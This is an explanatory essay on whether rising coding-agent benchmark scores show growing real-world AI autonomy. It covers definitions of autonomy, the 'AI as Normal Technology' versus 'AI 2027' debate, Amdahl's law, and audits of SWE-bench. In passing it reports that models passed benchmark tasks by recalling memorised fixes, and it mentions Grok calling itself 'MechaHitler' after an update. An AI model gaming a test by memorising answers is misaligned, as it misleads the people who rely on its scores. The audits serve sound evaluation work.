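# Whether coding-agent benchmark gains show rising real-world AI autonomy

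## Coding agents, benchmarks and what autonomy means

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop, reading files, running commands and editing code. Well-known examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Since 2024, coding agents' scores on standard tests of programming skill have risen very fast, and researchers disagree about what this shows. Some extrapolate from the rise to predict when AI systems will do AI research themselves. Others think the scores are weak evidence of how much work these systems can do without people. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about the word "autonomy", which people use for several different things.

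Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that computer scientists have used "agent" inconsistently since the 1970s and that the leading companies still do. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use. A system that picks its own next step but needs constant correction easily meets Anthropic's definition and barely meets OpenAI's. Anthropic's study of real usage, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), defines an agent more loosely, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code. A system can meet that definition even if it does its work badly or needs a person at every turn.

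### A bug fix, step by step

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built SWE-agent at Princeton. It is old by the standards of the field, but their paper, *SWE-agent*, describes how it works in unusual detail, and Codex runs the same basic loop. A job starts when the model receives some instructions and an issue, a written report that a piece of software isn't working correctly. At each step, the model writes a short passage of reasoning and one command. The surrounding software runs the command and returns the output as text, which the model reads before writing the next command.

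The agent usually uses its early steps to find the right file. SWE-agent's search commands return at most 50 matches; if there are more, the model gets a message to narrow the search. The model then opens a file and sees 100 lines at a time. In Yang and colleagues' example, the file is a 3,093-line solver for Diophantine equations (equations whose solutions must be whole numbers). The model writes that the code needs to check that all the powers in the equation are the same, and issues a command that replaces lines 404 to 407. A syntax checker inspects every edit. If an edit breaks the code's grammar, the system discards it, shows the error and has the model try again.

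After editing, the agent can run the project's tests, read the failures and edit again. When it is done, it submits a patch, a list of the changed lines. Yang and colleagues also set a budget of $4 per job, and a run that went over it submitted whatever edits existed. In ordinary software work, the patch would become a pull request, a proposed change that a project maintainer reads and accepts or rejects. In their experiment, a program applied the patch, ran a set of tests and counted the job as solved if every test passed, without anyone reading the patch.

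The scaffold is everything in this account other than the model: the prompts, the search and editing commands, the syntax checker and the budget. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* calls this the "harness". According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the model in Codex does the reasoning at each step, while the harness executes commands, collects their output, manages permissions and determines when the loop ends.

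Scaffolds can substantially change how many tasks a model completes. Yang and colleagues found that the same GPT-4 Turbo model fixed 11% of 300 bugs with a plain Linux command line and 18% with SWE-agent's commands. Adding tools did not always help. The agent fixed 15.7% with no search tool, but only 12% with one that showed matches one at a time, as human code editors do, because the model tended to page through every match and could exhaust its budget.

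Those results are from 2024 and used a 2024 model, and elaborate scaffolds may since have lost some of their advantage. *SWE-MILE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, describes a successor, mini-SWE-agent, that gives the model only a command line. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex because sceptical readers expected the commercial products to do much better. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), neither product beat the default scaffolds, though the comparison covered only two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. *SWE-MILE* also mentions Agentless, a system that gets competitive results by having the model follow a fixed sequence of steps (locate the fault, repair it, validate the repair). By most definitions Agentless is not an agent, so a good score on a coding-agent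 benchmark does not establish that the system chose its own steps.

### What a score stands for

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In the bug-fixing test, the task is to resolve an issue and the metric is the share of issues for which all tests pass. The phenomenon is less obvious, and might be skill at small, self-contained repairs, software engineering in general, or the capacity to do a software engineer's job. The same percentage would support very different claims depending on which of these the test is taken to measure.

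Most benchmarks for coding agents consist of verifiable tasks, whose results a program can score automatically. Automatic grading is consistent and requires little human effort, so researchers can compare dozens of models on hundreds of problems. But the program checks only what its writer thought to check. A patch can pass every test and still be unreadable, duplicate code that exists elsewhere in the project, or break something that no test covers. Programs also can't score a fair amount of technical work, such as deciding whether a bug is worth fixing or which research question to pursue for the next three months.

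Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers also had to measure traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Bean and colleagues break it into narrower questions, several of which apply to coding agents: whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the phenomenon, whether they resemble the real setting, and whether the score predicts later performance there. Their 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks for language models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half of the benchmark articles offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

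The review stops at 2024 and covers all kinds of language-model tests, so it is a weak guide to coding benchmarks. The bug-fixing test that Yang and colleagues used is more realistic than most, since its problems come from 12 real Python packages. But its realism is limited because each bug report is a task that somebody has already separated from a larger job, with the problem stated and a check for success provided.

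### Four things people call autonomy

People who say agents are becoming more autonomous may mean that agents can finish longer tasks. METR measures this with its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would take to do the task.

They may instead mean that agents finish tasks dependably, performing as well on a similar job tomorrow as they did today. An agent can easily be capable of long tasks without being dependable. Completing half of all five-hour tasks is impressive, but if nobody can tell which half succeeded without checking, a person still has to check every result.

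Whether an agent may act without a person's approval is a separate question, one of permission. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy entirely by permission, as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels follow the user's role, from "operator", who directs everything, up to "observer". They treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action therefore has less autonomy than one that can only do arithmetic but runs calculations in the background all day. Anthropic's researchers similarly treat autonomy as something that the model, the user and the product produce together, so nobody can determine it from the model alone.

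Finally, autonomy can mean initiative, or acting without a request. Most coding agents start when someone types an instruction, but others start on a timer. Anthropic had its model Claude rate 998,481 agent actions for autonomy and risk on scales from 1 to 10. A cluster of routine system-health checks, run during these scheduled "heartbeats", had one of the highest average autonomy scores (8.0) but an average risk of only 1.1. An agent can apparently show a lot of initiative in nearly trivial work.

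Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, shows that a model's time horizon can grow much longer without a matching gain in reliability or permission to act. METR estimated its 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, the highest figure it had published and nearly 80% longer than the 2 hours 42 minutes it had estimated for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At an 80% success rate, however, the horizon of Opus 4.5 was only 27 minutes, compared with 32 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so by this rough measure the newer model was no more reliable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* described the 27-minute figure as about the same as that of older models. As of February 2026, the default settings of Claude Code, the product in which many people used the model, still required the user to approve each action. A longer horizon also does not give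 an agent any initiative, because METR's evaluators assign the tasks.

These estimates are imprecise. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5. That interval overlaps heavily with the one for the OpenAI model. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) later raised the central estimate by 11% using a larger set of tasks. Anthropic points out that the figures measure the difficulty of the work by how long a person would need, in this case nearly five hours, and that the model may take far less time.

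The sense of autonomy that matters most in the dispute over coding scores is how much work a system completes to a usable standard without human direction, correction or checking. This requires a system to work reliably on long tasks. The permission an agent is given is a poor measure of this autonomy, because people can restrict an agent that doesn't need supervision or let one that does need it act alone.

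### The two sides

Arvind Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor is a PhD candidate there in the same field (Thompson, 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* was published on 15 April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool which people can and should keep under control, and that its large economic and social effects will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant. In their view, benchmark scores measure progress in methods but are little guide to useful applications. Kapoor also led the work on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents through nine benchmarks on standard infrastructure, and both men helped to write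 a proposal that developers should measure reliability separately from accuracy (summarised by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. Its *About Us* page also lists Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting tournament. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a story with specific dates about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its own AI systems to speed up its research. During 2027 those systems go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. In November 2025 the group added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year and that its median estimates were somewhat later. Kokotajlo and Lifland happened to be explaining the scenario on a podcast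 the day the Princeton essay appeared (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*).

The two camps agree on some points. *AI 2027* describes the agents of 2025 as impressive in theory "but in practice unreliable", which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) grant that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts were "eerily accurate" about the technology, although not about its social effects.

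### The inference in dispute

Neither side denies that scores have risen, or that the rise reflects some real improvement in the models. They disagree about whether agents' success at increasingly long, verifiable tasks under test conditions shows that agents will soon complete, without people, the kind of work that the test designers drew those tasks from. Chen, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues object that results at one level of scope need not carry over to another. An agent may do well in the laboratory and still run into limits in a specific use.

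Whether benchmark gains can be used to forecast real-world autonomy depends on how quickly agents improve at the parts of a job that tests leave out. If agents are worse at messy work than at tidy work but improve at both together, a forecaster can correct for the gap by moving the date later. If their judgement about what to do, or their ability to notice that a result is wrong, improves much more slowly than their scores, the trend line predicts when they will be able to complete the test rather than when they will be able to do the job.

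This matters far more for AI research than for ordinary software because better agents speed up the research that produces better agents. The AI Futures Project says its forecast for 2025 and 2026 relies heavily on extrapolating straight-line trends, including benchmark performance. From then on, its scenario depends on this feedback loop. In the scenario, OpenBrain's agents speed up its algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026, and by January 2027 they can triple the pace. A modest error in estimating how much of the research agents can take over would therefore compound, whether the estimate was too high or too low.

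Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that even AI systems able to improve themselves would be limited by the institutions and businesses that have to put them to use. That claim could be right even if the forecasters are right about coding agents. On the narrower question of whether agents can do research at all without people, a Princeton-led team that included Kapoor called the evidence "thin" as late as July 2026. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), forecasts of explosive progress depend on agents automating AI research, yet existing evaluations either use narrow, verifiable tasks that exclude open-ended research or send AI-written papers to overstretched peer reviewers whose verdicts vary with chance.

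## The case for slow change and the case for automated research

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about how fast AI will change the economy, while the AI Futures Project's is mainly about what will happen inside a few AI companies, so each side tends to see the other's evidence as irrelevant. For example, a hospital taking ten years to adopt a new system is good evidence about hospitals, but less so about AI companies, where researchers face few of the same constraints.

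### The argument for slow change

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor set out to state a worldview rather than defend a single proposition, so any list of premises is partly a reconstruction. The part of the argument that bears on benchmarks goes roughly like this:

1. New AI methods affect the economy only after companies turn them into products, people adopt the products and organizations change how they work. Each step takes time, and faster progress in methods does not remove the later delays.
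2. Benchmarks mostly measure methods. They are a poor guide to products, because the tasks that are easiest to score leave out much of what professionals do.
3. A product that acts on its own where mistakes are costly has to be reliable, and reliability lags behind capability.
4. Developers make products reliable largely by learning from failures in real use, and that experience accumulates slowly.

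They conclude that AI's large economic effects will take decades, even if benchmark scores keep rising quickly.

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrates the steps with programming. The language model is the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and the early adopters are individuals who make simple apps with it. His example of the last step, adaptation, is "extreme personalization", which presumably means software that people make for their own needs. Benchmarks usually measure only the language model, or at most the model and its scaffold.

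*AI as Normal Technology* uses the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, as its main example of poor construct validity. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the exam gives too much weight to subject knowledge, which language models retrieve well, and too little to skills that are hard to test on a computer. In a passage quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman's analysis of their essay, they extend the criticism to good coding benchmarks because these also rely on automatic grading.

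The criticism is surely right, but it does not show whether the omitted skills improve more slowly than the tested ones. The comparison to the bar exam is also somewhat unfair, because fixing reported bugs is part of a programmer's job, unlike answering exam questions for a lawyer.

Real-world experience matters to the argument because Narayanan and Kapoor expect consequential work to be more like driving than chess. As Second Thoughts recounts, the program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. But this took more than two decades, because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of testing. Narayanan and Kapoor add that companies keep much valuable knowledge secret or never write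 it down, and that new scientific knowledge often requires experiments on people, which societies rightly restrict.

It is much less clear that AI research is like driving. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, pressed Narayanan on this point in a published debate, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan said that the consequences of errors explain much of the difference between where agents work well and where they don't. He found tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop online, because a shopping agent's mistakes are expensive. By this standard, AI research looks fairly well suited to agents. A failed training experiment wastes time and computing power but injures nobody, and a company can run many of them in private. The premise about real-world feedback is therefore weakest for AI research, the case the forecasters care about most.

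Narayanan also told Cotra what would count against his view. One such result would be a system that became good at open-ended tasks through training on games. Another would be a shopping or wedding-planning agent that was reliable but too slow and expensive to sell. He expected the cost to fall soon enough, so such an agent would show that engineers could make agents reliable without years of deployment. As of 2025, he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would do that.

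The argument for slow change is partly a recommendation. Newman thinks it depends mostly on a prediction, that there is no fast path to extremely general AI, and a choice, that people will keep AI systems under supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to encourage that choice, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. The forecasters are unconvinced, pointing out that millions of people kept using Grok, the AI system built into the social network X, after a 2025 update led it to call itself "MechaHitler". One bad update is limited evidence about how companies will treat agents that handle money or run laboratories, but it shows that a company may release a system before testing it properly.

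### The argument from automated research

The forecasters start from a kind of work that seems to escape most of these delays. Their argument has a similar number of steps:

1. AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments on computers, at which coding agents are improving quickly.
2. AI companies can use new agents in their own research as soon as they have built them.
3. Better agents make research faster, and faster research produces better agents.
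4. Research can also remove the weaknesses of current systems, including their need for large amounts of experience.

They conclude that AI systems will eventually take over AI research entirely. Capabilities would then grow so quickly that the limits of current systems would be a poor guide to later ones.

The second premise is the easiest to defend. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to the Princeton essay, Scott Alexander and his colleagues argue that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will determine the pace. AI companies are lightly regulated, know how to use AI and already use their own models. They can build a model, turn it into a research tool and adopt it without having to persuade any customers.

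The two sides have also argued at length about AI adoption elsewhere. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for mundane work such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The surveys presumably differed in their questions and respondents. Neither result matters much to the argument about automated research, which requires only that AI companies adopt AI quickly.

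Alexander and his colleagues object to the comparison with driving. They point out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. They infer that self-driving cars took decades because AI systems have poor data efficiency, meaning they learn little from each hour of experience. Research could improve this, and they see no reason for the improvement to stop at the human level. The example does show that learning to drive need not take two decades. But a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning to see, move and anticipate what other people will do, so twenty hours greatly understates the experience involved. And even if data efficiency has no known limit, it doesn't follow that anyone will improve it soon.

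Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more research means proportionally more progress. In passages that the AI Futures Project quotes, they note that the number of AI papers doubles in under two years, yet one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of a decade. AI researchers also neglected neural networks for decades before those networks turned out to be the best approach. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. A large increase in AI-written research could therefore refine existing ideas without replacing them. The forecasters accept this risk, but the citation analysis is not strong evidence against them, because citations measure competition for human attention, and a company can use a result that its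 agents found even if no one cites it.

Some of the apparent disagreement about speed is about wording. Narayanan and Kapoor predict a gradual increase in automation rather than a single moment when self-improvement begins. Alexander and his colleagues say they don't predict a discontinuity either, because exponential growth is continuous. They compare it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

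A more serious objection is that institutions would hold back even self-improving systems, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor say that self-improvement is not a crux for them. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. The forecasters respond that a superintelligent system could help overcome such obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape, but they give little evidence that bureaucracies are slow because they lack intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

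They thought in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to that point. Others have since disagreed. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) wrote that he now believed AI research would be automated end to end. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he can see more of the relevant evidence than most people but also has a commercial interest. He called his view reluctant and was not sure society was ready for the consequences.

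The first premise in the forecasters' argument is probably the weakest. Writing code and running experiments may take up most of a researcher's day, but researchers also have to decide which experiments to run and whether to believe the results.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law comes from computer design. It gives the overall speedup of a job when only part of the job gets faster. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

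1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and agents can do 70 days' worth of the work a hundred times faster. Those 70 days shrink to 0.7, but the other 30 remain, so the project takes 30.7 days and goes about 3.3 times faster. If the agents can do 90 days' worth, the project takes 10.9 days and goes about 9.2 times faster. The same calculation gives the other values below.

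| Share of the work that agents speed up | Speedup if they do it 10 times faster | Speedup if they do it 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | none |

When agents can do 70% of the work, making them another ten times faster barely speeds up the work overall, but raising their share to 90% nearly triples the speedup. The largest gains come when the last few per cent of human work is automated.

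In November 2025, both sides published a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who brought them together and wrote the first draft. They agree that when AI automates one part of AI research, something else becomes the bottleneck, and total progress accelerates "but not dramatically so". The forecasters therefore don't claim that very good coding agents would be enough for an explosion. They expect the share of research that humans still do to shrink to zero.

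The joint essay uses "strong AGI" for systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. By definition, such systems would leave no share of the work for people. The forecasters expect companies to build them by automating their research. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build them in a laboratory, because that would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace of development.

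Several kinds of work could make up the remaining share, and agents could take over some more easily than others. Choosing a research question requires judgement, which may or may not improve along with coding. Agents that think faster would not shorten the wait for a training run, because the chips would run no faster. In *AI 2027*, as Second Thoughts describes it, many AI researchers watch the experiments closely and stop the unpromising ones early, which frees computing power for the rest. This would only partly solve the problem, because some experiments would still have to run to the end.

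Amdahl's law also assumes that people carry out the same project in the same way, and they might not. If code took almost no time to write, a team might try twenty ideas crudely instead of thinking hard about one, and so learn more than the formula suggests. Errors, however, would reduce the speedup. If the agents' 70 days of work shrank to 0.7 but people then needed ten days to check it, the project would take 40.7 days and the speedup would fall from 3.3 to about 2.5. The gap between capability and reliability therefore matters for research, even in a laboratory where mistakes injure nobody.

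Whether the human share is shrinking is an empirical question, and views on it have shifted somewhat. The joint essay says that AI before strong AGI "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods". Six months later, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors discussed Google's claim that a team of its agents had built an operating system. They criticized most of Google's account but said that it added to mounting evidence that agents can work autonomously or nearly so for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks. This concedes ground on the automatable part of software work, but it leaves open whether agents can take over research judgement, which the law makes so important.

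### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, takes a position between the two camps. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he identifies three assumptions behind recursive self-improvement: models can keep producing better models in a closed loop, each generation yields bigger improvements than the last, and the loop keeps running without losing efficiency.

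He thinks that the loop is real but that friction undermines all three assumptions. As a hypothetical example, if each generation of agents made research 50% faster than the previous one did, research would be about 58 times as fast after ten generations. If friction halved the gain each time, to 25%, then 12.5% and so on, research would never become 2.4 times as fast, no matter how many generations followed.

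Lambert's first source of friction is that agents are good at improving one metric at a time, such as a model's error on a test set, while a leading model has to do well on many at once. A model with higher measured accuracy is not always more useful to the people who work with it. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable product, he estimates that over 90% of the challenge lies in the last 1–3% of performance. He also recalls the excitement during his PhD about AutoML, software that searched automatically for better model designs, and says it never changed his job. He partly admits that this comparison is fairly weak, since AutoML could not read a paper or write a new training program.

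Lambert applies Amdahl's law to the person directing large numbers of agents. A researcher who directs three or four agents gains a lot. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions, so the ten-thousandth agent adds very little. Eventually the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments limit progress. Lambert adds that people will still decide who gets computing power. The early improvements he has in mind cost less than a million dollars a day, and he doubts that companies will give agents billions of dollars' worth of computing for their own experiments.

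Lambert agrees with the forecasters that engineering is becoming automated and that basic model research will follow, but he expects the trend to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He does not say which measure of progress should be linear, so his prediction is hard to test. His most doubtful claim, for which he gives little support, is that models will soon have the same difficulty as people in finding work for hundreds of agents. If a model could plan such work well, people's difficulty in doing so would matter far less, though computing power and money would still be limits.

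### What the two sides agree about benchmarks

The joint essay identifies several points of agreement that outsiders might have mistaken for disputes. Both sides expect most existing benchmarks to "saturate" within a few years, meaning that AI systems will match or exceed expert humans on every task in them. They think this could happen by 2027 or 2028 for all the capability tests in the technical reports of the leading 2025 models, including SWE-bench, and that a single system might do it without special tuning for each test. Saturation is therefore poor evidence for either worldview over the other.

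They also agree that there is a gap between benchmark scores and real usefulness. Asterisk reports that Narayanan and Kapoor consider the gap large. In their view, an AI system could resolve SWE-bench issues with superhuman skill and still be unable to start replacing software engineers. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen consider the gap important but smaller. Both sides accept that a system that does well on average can still fail worse than any person would in the worst case, but they think AI will be reliable enough to be useful where people can reasonably check the work.

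The most specific disagreement is about two benchmarks, RE-Bench and HCAST. RE-Bench consists of small research-engineering problems in machine learning. HCAST consists of software tasks that skilled people have also attempted, so researchers know how long each one takes a human. The forecasters regard both as important evidence of how close AI research is to automation, but Narayanan and Kapoor include RE-Bench among the tests they think have poor construct validity.

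The forecasters can reasonably argue that these tests are better than the bar exam. The tasks sample technical work that AI researchers do, and the human results provide a meaningful comparison for the scores. But the tasks, like the bug reports in SWE-bench, are defined before the agent starts. Excellent results would show that agents can greatly speed up the engineering part of research, but would be little evidence of how large that part is. By Amdahl's law, the overall speedup depends mostly on the size of that part.

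Evidence from actual research would be more informative. Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine having complete access to AI companies' internal records and finding that staff were rapidly deferring to AI systems across very broad areas, with the systems leading teams, handling procurement and moving significant amounts of money. Narayanan said this would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed.

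## SWE-bench scores, audits of the test and maintainers' reviews

Few people outside the AI companies can see internal records like those Cotra described, so the public argument about coding agents has relied mostly on tests. The best known is SWE-bench, from which Yang and colleagues took the 300 bugs for their SWE-agent experiments. The best scores on it and its successor rose from about 2% in 2023 to well over 90% in 2026. Several groups have tried to find out how informative these scores are by auditing the tests or showing the agents' work to people who maintain the software.

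### How the test works

To build SWE-bench, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved a written issue and that changed the project's test files, which suggests that the contributor had written a test for the fix. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

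For each task, the agent receives the text of the issue (195 words on average) and the project as it stood before the fix, typically several hundred thousand lines of code. It does not see the tests or the human fix (the "gold patch"). When the agent finishes, a program runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, plus a median of 51 tests that already passed and should still pass. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes. The average human fix changes about 33 lines in one or two files, so much of the difficulty is finding the right place in a large project rather than writing a lot of code.

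The contributors wrote these tests to check their own fixes and had no reason to define what any acceptable fix must do. This led to many of the flaws that auditors later found.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a nearly impossible task in the original set. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reports that a function ignores a setting called "copy" and asks whether they are missing something. The hidden test passes only if the new code issues a deprecation warning in the exact words that contributors chose in a discussion the agent never sees. To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks from the set. Three people rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious problem, which eliminated 68.3%. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators then assembled 500 of the remaining tasks into SWE-bench Verified,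 the version that most later scores refer to.

GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench with its best scaffold and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the increase came from Verified having a larger share of easier tasks. However, OpenAI found that scores also rose when it compared tasks of similar difficulty, most clearly for easier tasks, so the original test had understated what models could do.

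The screening made the test fairer but not broader. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that nearly half of the 500 tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django, and that five projects account for over 80%. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes. The developers who screened the tasks estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%. They expected only three to take more than four hours. These estimates may be too low, but the tasks are still small. When METR had engineers attempt four of the fixes rated at under 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

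The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are small partly because of how the researchers chose them. Requiring a merged fix that comes with its own tests favours isolated bugs, and the screening removed issues with vague descriptions. Verified mostly leaves out the parts of a software engineer's job that involve designing new features and working out what a vague request means.

### The rise in scores

In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on Verified in August 2024. Over the six months to February 2026, the best score on Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. More recently, Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, recorded Claude Opus 5 resolving 98% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 97% of those rated at 15 minutes to an hour, 90% of those rated at one to four hours and all three of the longest, or about 97% overall.

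These figures are not directly comparable. A search program picked some files for Claude 2, which then wrote a patch in a single attempt rather than working as an agent. Even when given the right files, it resolved only 4.8%. The later scores come from agents, on a version of the test with most of the unfair tasks removed. Scaffolds have also changed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, upgraded its own in February 2026, and models then performed significantly better, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A rise from 2% to 97% is too large for such changes to explain, but a difference of a few points between two published scores may have little to do with the models.

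### OpenAI's audits

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the problems.

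The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required an irrelevant detail of the human fix. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". This name does not appear in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that was not described in the issue. For instance, one pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

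Both flaws make scores too low. The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or about 16%. That is still more than the 5–10% error rate that Brand and Denain estimated eight months earlier, after checking 40 of the hardest tasks.

OpenAI also found that models had already seen some of the benchmark's problems, which makes their scores too high. The projects in SWE-bench are public, half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and AI companies train their models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, and all three showed that they had seen at least some of the problems. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue word for word, along with the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change and quoted the comment above it. GPT-5 had the answers and could try up to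 15 times per task, so it might have leaked hints, though OpenAI used another model to check for this. The exercise does not show how many points the models gained from having seen the problems before.

Models can also pass unfair tests by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from Django, the tests require a parameter named "edit_only" that the issue does not explicitly call for. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django may have added such a parameter around version 4.1. An engineer who had never seen the fix would probably fail this task, so it partly tests memory.

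If all 82 flawed problems were truly impossible to solve from the issue alone, no model could legitimately score much above 84%. Claude Opus 5 later scored about 97%, so it must have passed at least 60 of them. OpenAI's engineers may have judged some solvable problems impossible, since a capable agent can sometimes guess a function's name from the surrounding code. Or recent models may have learned many of the fixes in training. Both are probably true to some extent, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributes. OpenAI stopped reporting results on Verified, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". To stop agents from looking up answers during the test, Epoch cuts off their internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix, but this doesn't help if the model learned the answer in training.

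In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them (27.4% of the total) to be broken. Human engineers, five per task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The true share may be higher, because the tasks the filter did not flag were not examined as closely.

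The flaws in the two benchmarks bias scores in different directions:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | A correct patch fails because it differs from the human fix in an irrelevant detail | Too low |
| Underspecified issue | A patch fails because it lacks something the issue did not request | Too low |
| Misleading issue | An agent that follows the instructions fails | Too low |
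| Low-coverage tests | An incomplete patch passes | Too high |
| Training on the solutions | A model remembers the fix, or a requirement that the issue omits | Too high |

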